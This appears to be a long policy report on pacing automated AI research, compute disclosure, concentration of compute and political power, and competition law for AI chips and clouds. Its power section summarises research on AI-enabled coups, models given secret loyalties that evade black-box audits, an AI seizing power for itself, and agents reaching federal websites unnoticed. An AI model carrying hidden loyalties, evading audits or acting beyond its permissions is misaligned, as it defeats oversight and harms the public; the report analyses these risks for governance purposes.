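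Better methods would weaken the cap further by letting a company do more with the compute it keeps, but the cap would also slow the development of those methods. If compute fell to 23% of its former level and labour stayed the same, software progress would fall to about 51% of its old pace under the formula that Karthik Tadepalli applied to Anthropic. Efficiency that had been rising sixfold a year would rise about 2.5-fold. If AI agents did much of the labour and lost chips in the same proportion, and human researchers contributed little, the increase would be closer to 1.5-fold. Under this formula, the company's models would therefore keep improving even if it never bought another chip.

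That is an argument for measuring results as well as inputs. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed that labs compare perplexity, which rises and falls with a model's loss. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, said this was a better measure for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. But perplexity covers only pretraining, and different labs' scores are hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Perplexity also shows progress only after a company has trained the model, while compute records can show the work as it happens, so a regulator would probably need both.

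Another reason to doubt a cap is that foreign rivals could overtake American labs. Chinese labs are now six to seven months behind, but ChinaTalk argues that they would not be certain to take the lead if American labs slowed by a year. It reasons that Chinese labs learn so much from American ones that they would slow down too, and that they are short of chips. It also argues that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute, so American labs could give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than people expect. It concludes that with limits on compute, the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. The argument about compute is awkward for supporters of pacing, though, because if a lab can give up most of its research compute and lose little ground, the same cut also delays progress only a little.

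Larsen and Dean don't expect a one-year delay to be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to work out something more durable, such as an international agreement.

### Secrets and costs

A breakdown published every two weeks would help competitors. If a lab's R&D share suddenly rose from 60% to 75%, its rivals could guess that a large training run had started and plan their own releases accordingly. The logs behind the breakdown would be far more sensitive, since they would identify code, datasets and the people running each project. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such agreements, lists trade secrets and competition law among the legal risks.

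Companies can publish sensitive figures when they think it matters enough. OpenAI said that its perplexity scores give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Publishing each use's share of compute a few months late would make the figures less useful to rivals without hiding a company's priorities, though it would be too slow to enforce a cap.

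Logging and auditing would take staff and new systems, but a company would lose more from the research it gave up. Moving 46% of OpenAI's fleet would redirect chips that rent for roughly $16 billion a year at early 2026 H100 rates. OpenAI would still have the chips and could sell most of their time, so it would lose the value of the research rather than the full $16 billion. That loss could be far larger if its rivals didn't slow down as well. A lab acting alone would therefore take a much bigger risk than one whose rivals all moved at the same time.

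### Should companies wait for a threshold?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would pace automated AI research only under certain conditions. Its report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing this research. IFP thinks the evidence on how fast AI research will accelerate, and how dangerous that would be, is too uncertain to justify slowing down now. It would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to customers and new applications, or to research that makes further automation safer.

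Both plans would move compute to much the same places, but they differ on when to start. Dean and Larsen's cap could begin in January 2027, and anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion may be close has reason to prefer an early date. IFP's approach has little downside if the danger turns out to be small, and people who disagree about the future might still agree in advance on what would change their minds. IFP also says that a "paced" version of automated research could still improve capabilities much faster than research does today.

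The weak point of a conditional plan is deciding whether somebody has crossed the threshold. For example, METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If experts with unusual access can only say that it looks that way, a government with less information would struggle to act promptly.

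IFP wants governments and companies to prepare now. It recommends that companies publish more about automated research, and that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation receive at least $84 million a year. It also proposes a consortium with industry to develop verification technology and build a data centre whose use outsiders can fully verify. So it disagrees with Dean and Larsen more about whether to cap compute before a particular danger appears than about whether to measure it.

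### Reporting to a regulator instead of the public

Companies could also disclose how they divide their compute to a small group of people rather than to the public. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and how well people oversee it. Four of the five researchers are at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, or were fellows there when they worked on the paper. One of the metrics is the distribution of compute, which the researchers consider relatively straightforward for companies to track. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

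Publishing only industry-wide figures would protect labs' secrets but hide the differences between labs, which outsiders most want to see. If one lab used 2% of its research compute for safety and another of the same size used 10%, the published average would be 6%, and customers, employees and investors couldn't tell which lab used more. A regulator that saw both figures could ask the first lab to explain its lower share. Confidential reporting therefore makes sense mainly where a regulator has the expertise and authority to act on the reports.

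Chan and colleagues also warn that no single metric tracks AI automation or its effects perfectly, so they would read several together. Two of their other metrics, the number of researchers and how they spend their time, would help to interpret a figure like Anthropic's 6%. If safety teams made up 20% of researchers and used 6% of the compute, their work might need fewer chips, or they might not have enough. A staff survey could help show which. If safety had a small share of both researchers and compute, it would be much harder to argue that the company was investing in safety in some other way.

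### What embedded evaluators can see

Outside evaluators have recently gained access that they could use to check compute figures. According to Holland & Knight, when Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace itself in September 2026, the first step he proposed was to place independent evaluators inside frontier labs, with continuing access to internal systems, training processes and safety practices. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

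OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. An evaluator whose scope is the behaviour of one model may therefore never see how the company divides its chips.

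Access to a company's systems isn't enough to audit its compute. Six people can't inspect every job on a large fleet, and they have to rely heavily on the company's own classification of jobs unless it keeps the kind of logs that Dean and Larsen describe. Evaluators also can't publish everything they see, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report on acceleration showed.

But a compute share is a single number, and an evaluator could confirm it without revealing anything about individual projects. Anthropic says its outside evaluators will monitor key measurements such as those it published in September. If METR's staff can see the job records, they could say whether the next safety figure is accurate and whether the week in July was typical.

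## Concentrated compute and political power

Governing a country, overthrowing a government or building something enormous requires help from other people, who can refuse. Some researchers fear that AI will weaken this check because it can do work that once needed many willing people. They argue that compute limits how much of this work AI can do, so whoever allocates the compute could direct that work without needing workers' consent. If so, a few people who control most of the compute could gain power over everyone else.

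### Work that once needed willing people

*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the Manhattan Project and Amazon as examples of undertakings whose leaders had to persuade a large workforce that the work was good, or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Coups can need fewer people. In several past cases a few battalions took power, but they still had to persuade the other forces not to intervene.

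People can also have influence without refusing anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests because they needed human participation to thrive. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, that reason would weaken, and people could lose influence without anyone attempting a coup.

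AI already does some work that used to need skilled staff. Claude, for example, led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026. But AI still depends heavily on people. According to Tunguz, an investor writing about OpenAI's figures, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Replacing most of an army or a civil service with AI is still a forecast.

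### How many AI workers can a company run?

The second premise can be written as a formula:

number of AI workers = compute assigned / compute per worker

Here, one AI worker means enough compute to do in a day what a person does in an eight-hour working day, on tasks the model can already do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated how many such workers OpenAI could run using GPT-5, its main model in late 2025. The example below takes one value from each of Epoch AI's ranges.

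| Assumption | Example | Epoch AI's range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips assigned to inference | 480,000 H100e | One estimate |
| Share of rated speed achieved | 12% | 5–30% |
| FLOPs per token | 300 billion | 100–600 billion |
| Tokens needed to match one working day | 2.5 million | 0.8–8 million |

The assigned compute is 480,000 chips × 1,979 trillion operations a second × 86,400 seconds × 12%, or about 10²⁵ FLOPs a day. Each AI worker needs 300 billion × 2.5 million = 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs a day. The compute is therefore enough for about 13 million AI workers, six times the staff of the world's largest employer.

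The answer is very uncertain. Taking the least favourable value from each range gives less than 1 million, and taking the most favourable gives about 300 million. Epoch AI's own median is lower than the example's result, at 7 million. Epoch AI also used usage statistics and settled on about 19 trillion tokens a day, whereas the example implies about 33 trillion. *Compute as People*, by Milkweed, estimates that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour. At that rate, chips running around the clock would supply the labour of about 2.9 million workers. Dividing the same compute by a rough guess at the computing power of a human brain gives only about 100,000.

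Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet had grown to 1.74 million H100e by the end of 2025. If half of that went to inference, the example's other assumptions would give about 24 million workers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. That would provide as much thinking time as 150 million people working eight hours a day, but the forecast depends on large efficiency gains.

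The example also exposes a problem for the argument, because many companies and governments could afford an AI workforce the size of the Manhattan Project's. One H100 supports about 27 workers, so the workforce would need fewer than 5,000 chips, which rent for about $100 million a year at early 2026 prices. Even under the least favourable assumptions, it would cost about $1.5 billion a year. If AI workers are this cheap, having many of them gives little power over rivals who can also have them. Power would come from having far more AI workers than everyone else, or much better ones.

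### Would the workers obey?

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, and a company that controls the training can also remove those refusals. Someone who wants to use AI to gain political power therefore needs control of the model as well as the compute. Amazon, for example, owns the chips at Project Rainier, but that doesn't let it make Claude carry out Amazon's plans. It could only cut Anthropic off and run another model there.

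The most developed version of the argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought. It describes three routes to power for a very small group, even in an established democracy:

- A head of state or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The leaders of an AI project give its systems a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
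- A few people in a company or government keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking.

Compute matters most for the third route, because the group's advantage depends on how much of this AI it can run in private. For the first route, the leader's existing authority over the army matters more than owning chips.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to make and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several stakeholders. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, watch frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a plotter would have to corrupt more than one company's models.

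Auditing AI models for secret loyalties is hard. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave models of three sizes a secret loyalty and then tested them without looking inside them. Auditors did better when they knew whom the model served, but they still missed most cases. Checking the training data worked much better. An outside auditor who can only question the finished model therefore offers little protection, and companies would have to open their training data to auditors as well.

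Compute records could help reveal a hidden workforce only if it were very large. Dean and Larsen thought stronger auditing could limit errors in a company's reported compute to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company with OpenAI's fleet could hide about 104,000 H100e, enough for nearly 3 million workers under the assumptions above. Company-wide totals could therefore look normal, so an auditor looking for signs of a coup would have to ask what the largest unexplained jobs were doing.

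A reader replying to *AI-Enabled Coups* on LessWrong warned that an AI with its own goals might take power for itself rather than for the plotters. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power, and they couldn't easily have people controlling those systems at the same time. This risk should discourage a careful plotter, but it won't stop one who is confident that the AI is loyal.

### Rivals and open models

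For now, other labs are probably the strongest check on any one lab. OpenAI, the lab that uses the most compute, had about 11% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, assuming a total of 16 million H100e. Some of the other 89% or so could already run rival AI workers.

Cotra observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. For a lab with 11% of the world's compute to match the combined AI workforce of everyone else, each of its AI workers would have to use about an eighth as much compute as theirs. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the rate Anson Ho and colleagues estimated for training, the lab would need a lead of about 14 months (ln 8.2 / ln 6 ≈ 1.17 years). No lab has a lead that long, although a shorter one could be enough against rivals who failed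 to cooperate.

A lead of a few months can become much more valuable if progress keeps accelerating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that under super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises, an early leader pulls proportionally further ahead even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose lab A's capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on, and lab B follows three months behind. After its first doubling, A is 1.2 times as capable as B. After its third, it is twice as capable, and a little over two months later it is almost five times as capable. Cotra expects something like this if AI greatly accelerates AI research, and warns that people might have to rely on the leader's AI to protect them from that same AI.

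Keeping the labs evenly matched would prevent this, but Cotra notes that it would be hard to arrange and that a close race leaves less time for safety work. Cotra prefers requiring companies to sell access to any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. The first rule would stop a lab from keeping a better model to itself, but the lab could still run more copies than its customers could unless a regulator also looked at how it divided its compute.

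Open-weight models have a similar limit. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter calling for wider use of them, and more than 270 had signed by early August. But Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* points out that running the models takes computing power and expertise. Anyone can download the weights, but in the example above a million AI workers would still need about 37,000 H100s. Open models therefore do more to stop one lab from having the only good model than to stop it from having the largest AI workforce. They offer less protection if the best open model falls far behind the best private one.

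### Who could stop a company?

A company that rents chips to an AI lab could check the lab's power by switching off the chips or refusing to renew the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so this check applies to them, and SpaceX will soon be able to take its chips back from Anthropic with 90 days' notice. It doesn't apply to Google, Meta or SpaceX, which own most of the compute their labs use. The provider also has to know that something is wrong and be willing to lose the rental income. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic, so if they shut it down they would lose money on their investment as well.

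A board can dismiss its chief executive, but when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and the board soon took him back. Employees can therefore be powerful, but they may use that power to keep an executive in place.

Employees can also warn the public. In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa describe Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic after three years of work on pretraining there and at OpenAI. He said that neither company was acting responsibly, and current Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with part of what he said. This check weakens as AI agents become able to take over employees' work, because a resignation then hurts the company less.

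Governments have stronger powers, and the United States has already used export rules to cut off some foreign customers. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) considers governments the main obstacle to a takeover by a company, because they can see it becoming too powerful and have the means to stop it. The writer estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, with about 8% for the routes involving only a company leader. These estimates are conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and reliably doing what its controllers want. They are also based largely on the writer's intuition, so the ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages.

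A government that acts too slowly, or depends on a company's AI for its own defence, can fail to stop that company. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told Qureshi that checks and balances developed over centuries for human speeds and abilities, and may not work when vast AI workforces act much faster. A court order that takes six months would be soon enough to enforce a contract, but it might come too late if a lab's lead could become overwhelming in two months.

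### When a government wants the power

In nonplus's estimate, heads of government account for most of the risk. Two routes contribute more than any others. An authoritarian state could pull ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader could join forces with a top AI company instead of keeping it in check. Courts, legislators, civil servants and rival companies could still resist, but the leader might be able to replace some of the officials with AI.

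Nationalising the labs would stop their chief executives from seizing power, but it would make this second danger worse. An elected leader with a single state AI project would have fewer people to win over than one who needed help from five competing labs. A commenter on Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering a state, and would bring its own problems of concentrated power.

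In September 2026 CBS asked Dario Amodei whether he would give up Anthropic's technology to the government. According to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he replied that one government could abuse it as easily as one company could, and suggested some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments. This could reduce the danger of a coup, since no single leader could take control alone. Setting it up would take years, as Amodei admitted, and his company would run the technology in the meantime. Joint oversight also wouldn't answer Obsolete's objection that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all, a decision the labs have made for everyone else.

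### Is it safer to have few holders or many?

In November 2026, after Huang's resignation, the law professor Nikolas Guggenberger argued in the Los Angeles Times for having many holders of computing power, because markets spread decisions among many people and so keep one person's mistake from becoming a national crisis. Guggenberger wrote that five men effectively control frontier AI, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of American economic growth in late 2025 to AI. Huang's absence did not cause a national crisis, and Nvidia's shares recovered when he returned. Guggenberger's other examples are better evidence. A failure at Amazon's cloud business in 2025 cut millions of people off from important applications, and in January 2021 a handful of executives decided whether an American president could use their platforms.

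Dividing compute equally among independent companies makes it less likely that all of it is subject to disastrous decisions at once, but more likely that some of it is. Suppose each company has a 10% chance of making a disastrous decision in a given year. If one company holds all the compute, there is a 10% chance that such a decision affects all of it. With five equal, independent companies, the chance that all five make one in the same year is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

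Having five holders of compute is safer than having one if each failure stays inside one company, as a bankruptcy might, but riskier if a single failure can harm everyone, for example if a company loses control of a dangerous model. Today's labs aren't fully independent, since they buy from many of the same chip makers and rent from one another. Cotra adds that companies are likely to train their AI in broadly similar ways, so their systems could share faults.

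A few holders are also easier to supervise than many. A regulator with 60 inspectors could assign 12 to each of five companies, but only one to each of 60. This helps only if the inspectors have real authority. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) criticises a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives and President Trump signed at the White House in September 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties. Görgen also describes how OpenAI's agents accessed websites of two federal agencies without the company noticing at the time, so a board may not know what to report.

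*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentration nor wide access is automatically safe, and that concentration alone doesn't mean a catastrophe will follow. Much depends on whether people can challenge decisions and correct mistakes. A few closely supervised companies could be safer than many unsupervised ones, provided that courts, legislators and the public can also restrain the government that supervises them. Without those restraints, a would-be autocrat could easily capture the companies for the same reasons that they are easy to supervise.

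Spreading compute among many companies would do less to prevent the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They expect companies and states to replace people with AI because they would otherwise lose to competitors that do. Competition among a hundred companies could therefore leave most people with as little influence as competition among five.

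## Competition law and the supply of compute

Competition authorities have long dealt with suppliers that control something their rivals need. In 1887 the US Congress required railroads to charge "reasonable and just" rates and banned discriminatory ones, and three years later the Sherman Act outlawed monopolisation, as Goble (2026) recounts in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*. An authority usually has to define a market, show that a company dominates it, and show that the company used its position to shut out competitors, because these laws don't forbid a company to be big.

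It is hard to prove that a cloud company is dominant. In early 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 28% of the global cloud market, Microsoft's Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%, according to UA.News' *EU may designate Amazon and Microsoft cloud services as gatekeepers*. American courts usually require a share well above half to find a monopoly, and the European Commission rarely finds dominance below 40%. Google's quarter of the world's AI compute would also be below these levels. Nvidia is more likely to be found dominant, although an authority would have to decide whether Google's TPUs belong in the same market as Nvidia's chips.

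### Refusing a rival or raising its costs

A company that rents out chips and also sells AI models may gain by refusing to supply another lab. Suppose it makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar the lab pays for compute, and each of those dollars supports two dollars of the lab's sales. If the supplier refused and a fifth of those sales moved to its own models at a 50% profit margin, it would gain 20 cents and lose 30 per dollar of compute. If two fifths moved, it would gain 40 cents and the refusal would be profitable.

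A supplier loses even less money by refusing a customer during a shortage, because it can rent the same chips to someone else. It also has a good excuse, since it can truthfully say it has no chips to spare.

American law generally lets even a monopolist choose its customers. The exceptions are narrow, such as when a monopolist ends a profitable arrangement with a competitor in order to damage that competitor. In the EU, an authority challenging a refusal to supply normally has to show that the input is indispensable, that the refusal would eliminate effective competition, and that the supplier had no good reason to refuse. A lab that can rent from several cloud providers would struggle to show that any one of them is indispensable.

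The best evidence on how cloud companies behave comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which required Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over internal documents about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) quotes one cloud company's complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs, and that this encouraged hoarding. In 2023 a cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs in bursts and couldn't sign long contracts. These documents are good evidence that big customers crowded out small ones, but they don't show a supplier withholding chips to weaken a competitor, which the staff raised only as a possibility.

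A supplier can also keep a rival as a customer but charge it too much to compete. Suppose a cloud company sells an AI service for $8 and charges a rival $6 for the compute behind it. A rival with $3 of other costs loses $1 on every sale if it matches the $8 price, even if it is just as efficient as the cloud company's own lab. EU law can treat this "margin squeeze" as an abuse if the supplier is dominant. US law rarely does unless the supplier already had a duty to deal with the rival.

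To prove a squeeze, an authority would need to know what the cloud company's own lab effectively pays for compute, and companies don't publish that figure. The FTC's staff found that some partners got much larger discounts than the cloud companies advertised, but couldn't tell how these compared with the discounts other customers negotiated privately.

### Learning a customer's plans

The FTC's evidence is stronger on cloud companies' access to their partners' information. A lab has to tell its supplier roughly how much compute it will need and when, but the partnerships gave cloud companies much more information than that. At least one cloud company saw its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the future needs of AI infrastructure. Another had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train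 its own models on them.

An authority would still have to prove that the supplier's use of this information harmed competition. That is difficult if the lab agreed to share it, perhaps in return for money and chips. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) removes much of the difficulty when the supplier is a designated "gatekeeper", because it forbids gatekeepers to use business customers' private data to compete with those customers.

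### Tying scarce chips to other products

The US Department of Justice has asked whether Nvidia unfairly offered customers larger allocations of AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from the chip start-up Groq. An October 2026 Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, attributes this to two unnamed people. Nvidia declined to comment.

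Scarcity could make such an offer hard to refuse. If a customer can get 7,000 GPUs alone or 10,000 with Nvidia's networking equipment, a competing networking company has to offer a discount worth as much to the customer as the extra 3,000 GPUs. To prove unlawful tying, the department would have to show that the products are separate, that Nvidia has market power in GPUs, that it effectively made customers take the second product, and that competition in the market for that second product suffered. Nvidia could reply that its products work better together, or that scarce chips should go to customers who are ready to install complete systems. Its sales records and internal messages would probably matter more than these general arguments.

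### Influence without a merger

A cloud company can influence a lab without buying it. The FTC's staff found that some partnerships gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, a right to be consulted, or a share of the lab's revenue. At least one partnership effectively stopped the lab from releasing a new model on its own service before the partner's cloud had it. One person sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years.

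The US Clayton Act can apply to the purchase of a minority stake if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. EU merger rules usually apply only if the buyer gains control, while British rules require only "material influence". In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 and had not gained control since.

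Companies can also get much of what a merger would bring by hiring a start-up's leaders and licensing its technology. Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) gives several examples, including Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq, Microsoft's $650 million deal with Inflection, and Google's deal to bring back Noam Shazeer. American authorities are investigating some of these deals. They would have to show that a licence and job offers together amount to an acquisition, and that it is likely to harm competition.

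Purchases of small companies can escape EU merger review because it normally requires at least two of the companies to have EU turnover above €250 million, as *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) explains. Nvidia agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open AI models, for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million, which is below that threshold. The Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently, even though Run:ai was also below the threshold. Nvidia challenged that review, and an EU court plans to rule on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission may find it harder to examine the Hugging Face deal.

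### The open investigations

| Authority | Company | Main issue | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US FTC | Microsoft | Software licences, cloud lock-in and bundled AI | Open since November 2024 |
| US FTC | Arm | Control of processor designs while competing in data-centre chips | Investigation reported in May 2026 |
| US Department of Justice | Nvidia | Sales practices, chip allocations and acquisitions | Open in October 2026, with no lawsuit |
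| European Commission | Amazon and Microsoft | Gatekeeper status for their clouds | Final decision due within weeks |
| UK CMA | Microsoft | "Strategic market status", which would allow special rules | Open in June 2026 |

The Nvidia investigation deals most directly with who gets AI chips. The FTC's investigation of Microsoft began with the company's older software. The agency is examining whether Microsoft makes Windows and Office harder or more expensive to use on rival clouds, and in early 2026 it sent demands for information to at least six competitors, according to News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices*. But about a third of the questions it sent Microsoft in late 2024 concerned AI. They covered training costs, shortages of data-centre capacity, and whether investing in OpenAI had led Microsoft to drop competing projects.

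In Britain, the CMA's investigation also starts from Microsoft's business software. Adshead (2026) reports in *The £1,100 lock-in* that AI featured prominently in the responses the CMA received.

The European case needs less proof, because the DMA sets rules in advance and a designation doesn't require a finding of abuse. In June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure are gatekeepers, although neither meets the law's usual thresholds for users and revenue, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* reports that the two companies have 55% of the European cloud market. AWS replies that the market is competitive and that another EU law, the Data Act, already covers switching between providers. Microsoft points to the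 growth of Google Cloud.

Once designated, the companies would have six months to comply with rules on interoperability, lock-in and favouring their own products, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*. These rules would make it easier for customers to leave, but wouldn't oblige either company to provide chips to a start-up.

Competitors can also sue without waiting for a government. Mondaq's *Antitrust Lawyers* predicts that private cases will move faster than government ones because politics and staff shortages hold them back less. A start-up that depends on a supplier for its next chips would still have reason to hesitate before suing it.

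### Reasons to hold back

Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, has been wary of acting on predictions. Earlier that month, as a commissioner, he voted to publish the staff report but dissented from its section on possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) told readers to skip that section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". The staff had written that assessing the partnerships' effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. Ferguson also warned against letting big technology companies reduce a threat to themselves by controlling AI developers.

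In August 2026 Ferguson called competition among language model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to near-weekly releases (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). He saw more danger in chips, energy and construction, where a monopolist could squeeze AI developers or a company could buy control of a bottleneck. He also said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. That is true of the training run for a model of a given quality, but a new lab would also have to pay for experiments and for serving customers.

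Suppliers' behaviour is some reason for restraint in enforcing competition law. Google and SpaceX rent chips to Anthropic, a direct competitor, and OpenAI, which once had to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider, now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave. Rental prices for H100s rose across the market, which looks much more like a shortage than one monopolist raising prices. Rental prices for some newer chips fell once supply grew.

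Large companies can also take risks that small ones can't. One cloud company noted in an internal document, which the FTC obtained, that it could resell the new infrastructure or use it internally if its AI partner ran out of money. A smaller builder would have fewer other uses for a multibillion-dollar site. Breaking up the biggest suppliers during a shortage could therefore delay construction of the data centres that would end it.

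Today's supply deals are weaker evidence about the future. SpaceX will soon be able to take its chips back at short notice, and Google could offer worse terms when its contract ends. Many of the new cloud companies also depend on Nvidia for chips and on lenders for money, so they may not remain strong competitors if either becomes harder to get.

### What a bust could do

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (November 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, warned that a railroad-style bust could let dominant AI companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, bankers such as J.P. Morgan reorganised many bankrupt American railroads into a few large systems.

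The AI boom is larger relative to the economy than the railroad boom was. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American spending on AI data centres will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.24% for railroads between 1870 and 1890, according to Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*.

A bust could make the supply of compute more concentrated. Suppose a neocloud owes $10 billion and rents fall by half, leaving its data centres worth $6 billion. It defaults, and its lenders look for a buyer. Other neoclouds can't borrow, so the highest bid comes from a hyperscaler, which also gains by removing a competitor. American merger guidelines can excuse such a purchase if the target is failing, can't reorganise in bankruptcy and couldn't find a buyer that would harm competition less. All three conditions would be easier to meet in a general slump.

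The newer suppliers already look exposed. Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* cites the economist Dean Baker as saying that CoreWeave was paying 16% interest on long-term debt in late 2026. Labs could also suffer. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* reports that some model developers were offering discounts of up to 75% in mid-2026, and describes the price war as a bet that the survivors will later dominate. If that is right, fierce competition now could lead to much less competition later, and Ferguson's evidence would be a poor guide to the market in five years.

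A bust isn't certain, and it might not leave the dominant companies with money to spare. In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix 2026), Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University said that J.P. Morgan expected $5 trillion of investment by 2030, compared with AI revenue in the tens of billions. He said he could be wrong if businesses adopt AI quickly, and Anthropic's revenue alone has since reached a rate of $68 billion a year. The hyperscalers have other profitable businesses, but most already need outside money to keep building, so they might have little cash for takeovers. Cheap second-hand chips could also help new companies start.

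Sumit Sharma (2026) argues in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that authorities should unwind the large companies' shareholdings in labs before any bust, because these stakes weaken competition and could spread one company's failure to the others. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and a fall in the stake's value would reduce them. But a forced sale in a slump would probably bring a low price, so it would be safer to set a long deadline for selling while other investors are still willing to buy.

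### Four possible AI markets

How urgent this is depends on where the market is heading. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sets out four scenarios based on how interchangeable AI models become and how much capital it takes to build one. For each scenario, the table adds the facts that would point to it and the policy that would matter most.

| Scenario | Models | Capital needed | Facts that would point to it | Policy that would matter most |
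|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Interchangeable | Low | Small developers catch up cheaply | Easy switching between clouds |
| Brent Crude AI | Interchangeable | High | Model prices fall, but few can afford the compute | Merger control and fair access to chips |
| Specialized Frontiers | Different in each specialist field | Low | Private data beats scale in fields such as medicine | Limits on exclusive data deals |
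| Big AI | Different | High | One or two labs pull away and keep prices high | Separation of businesses and duties on the labs |

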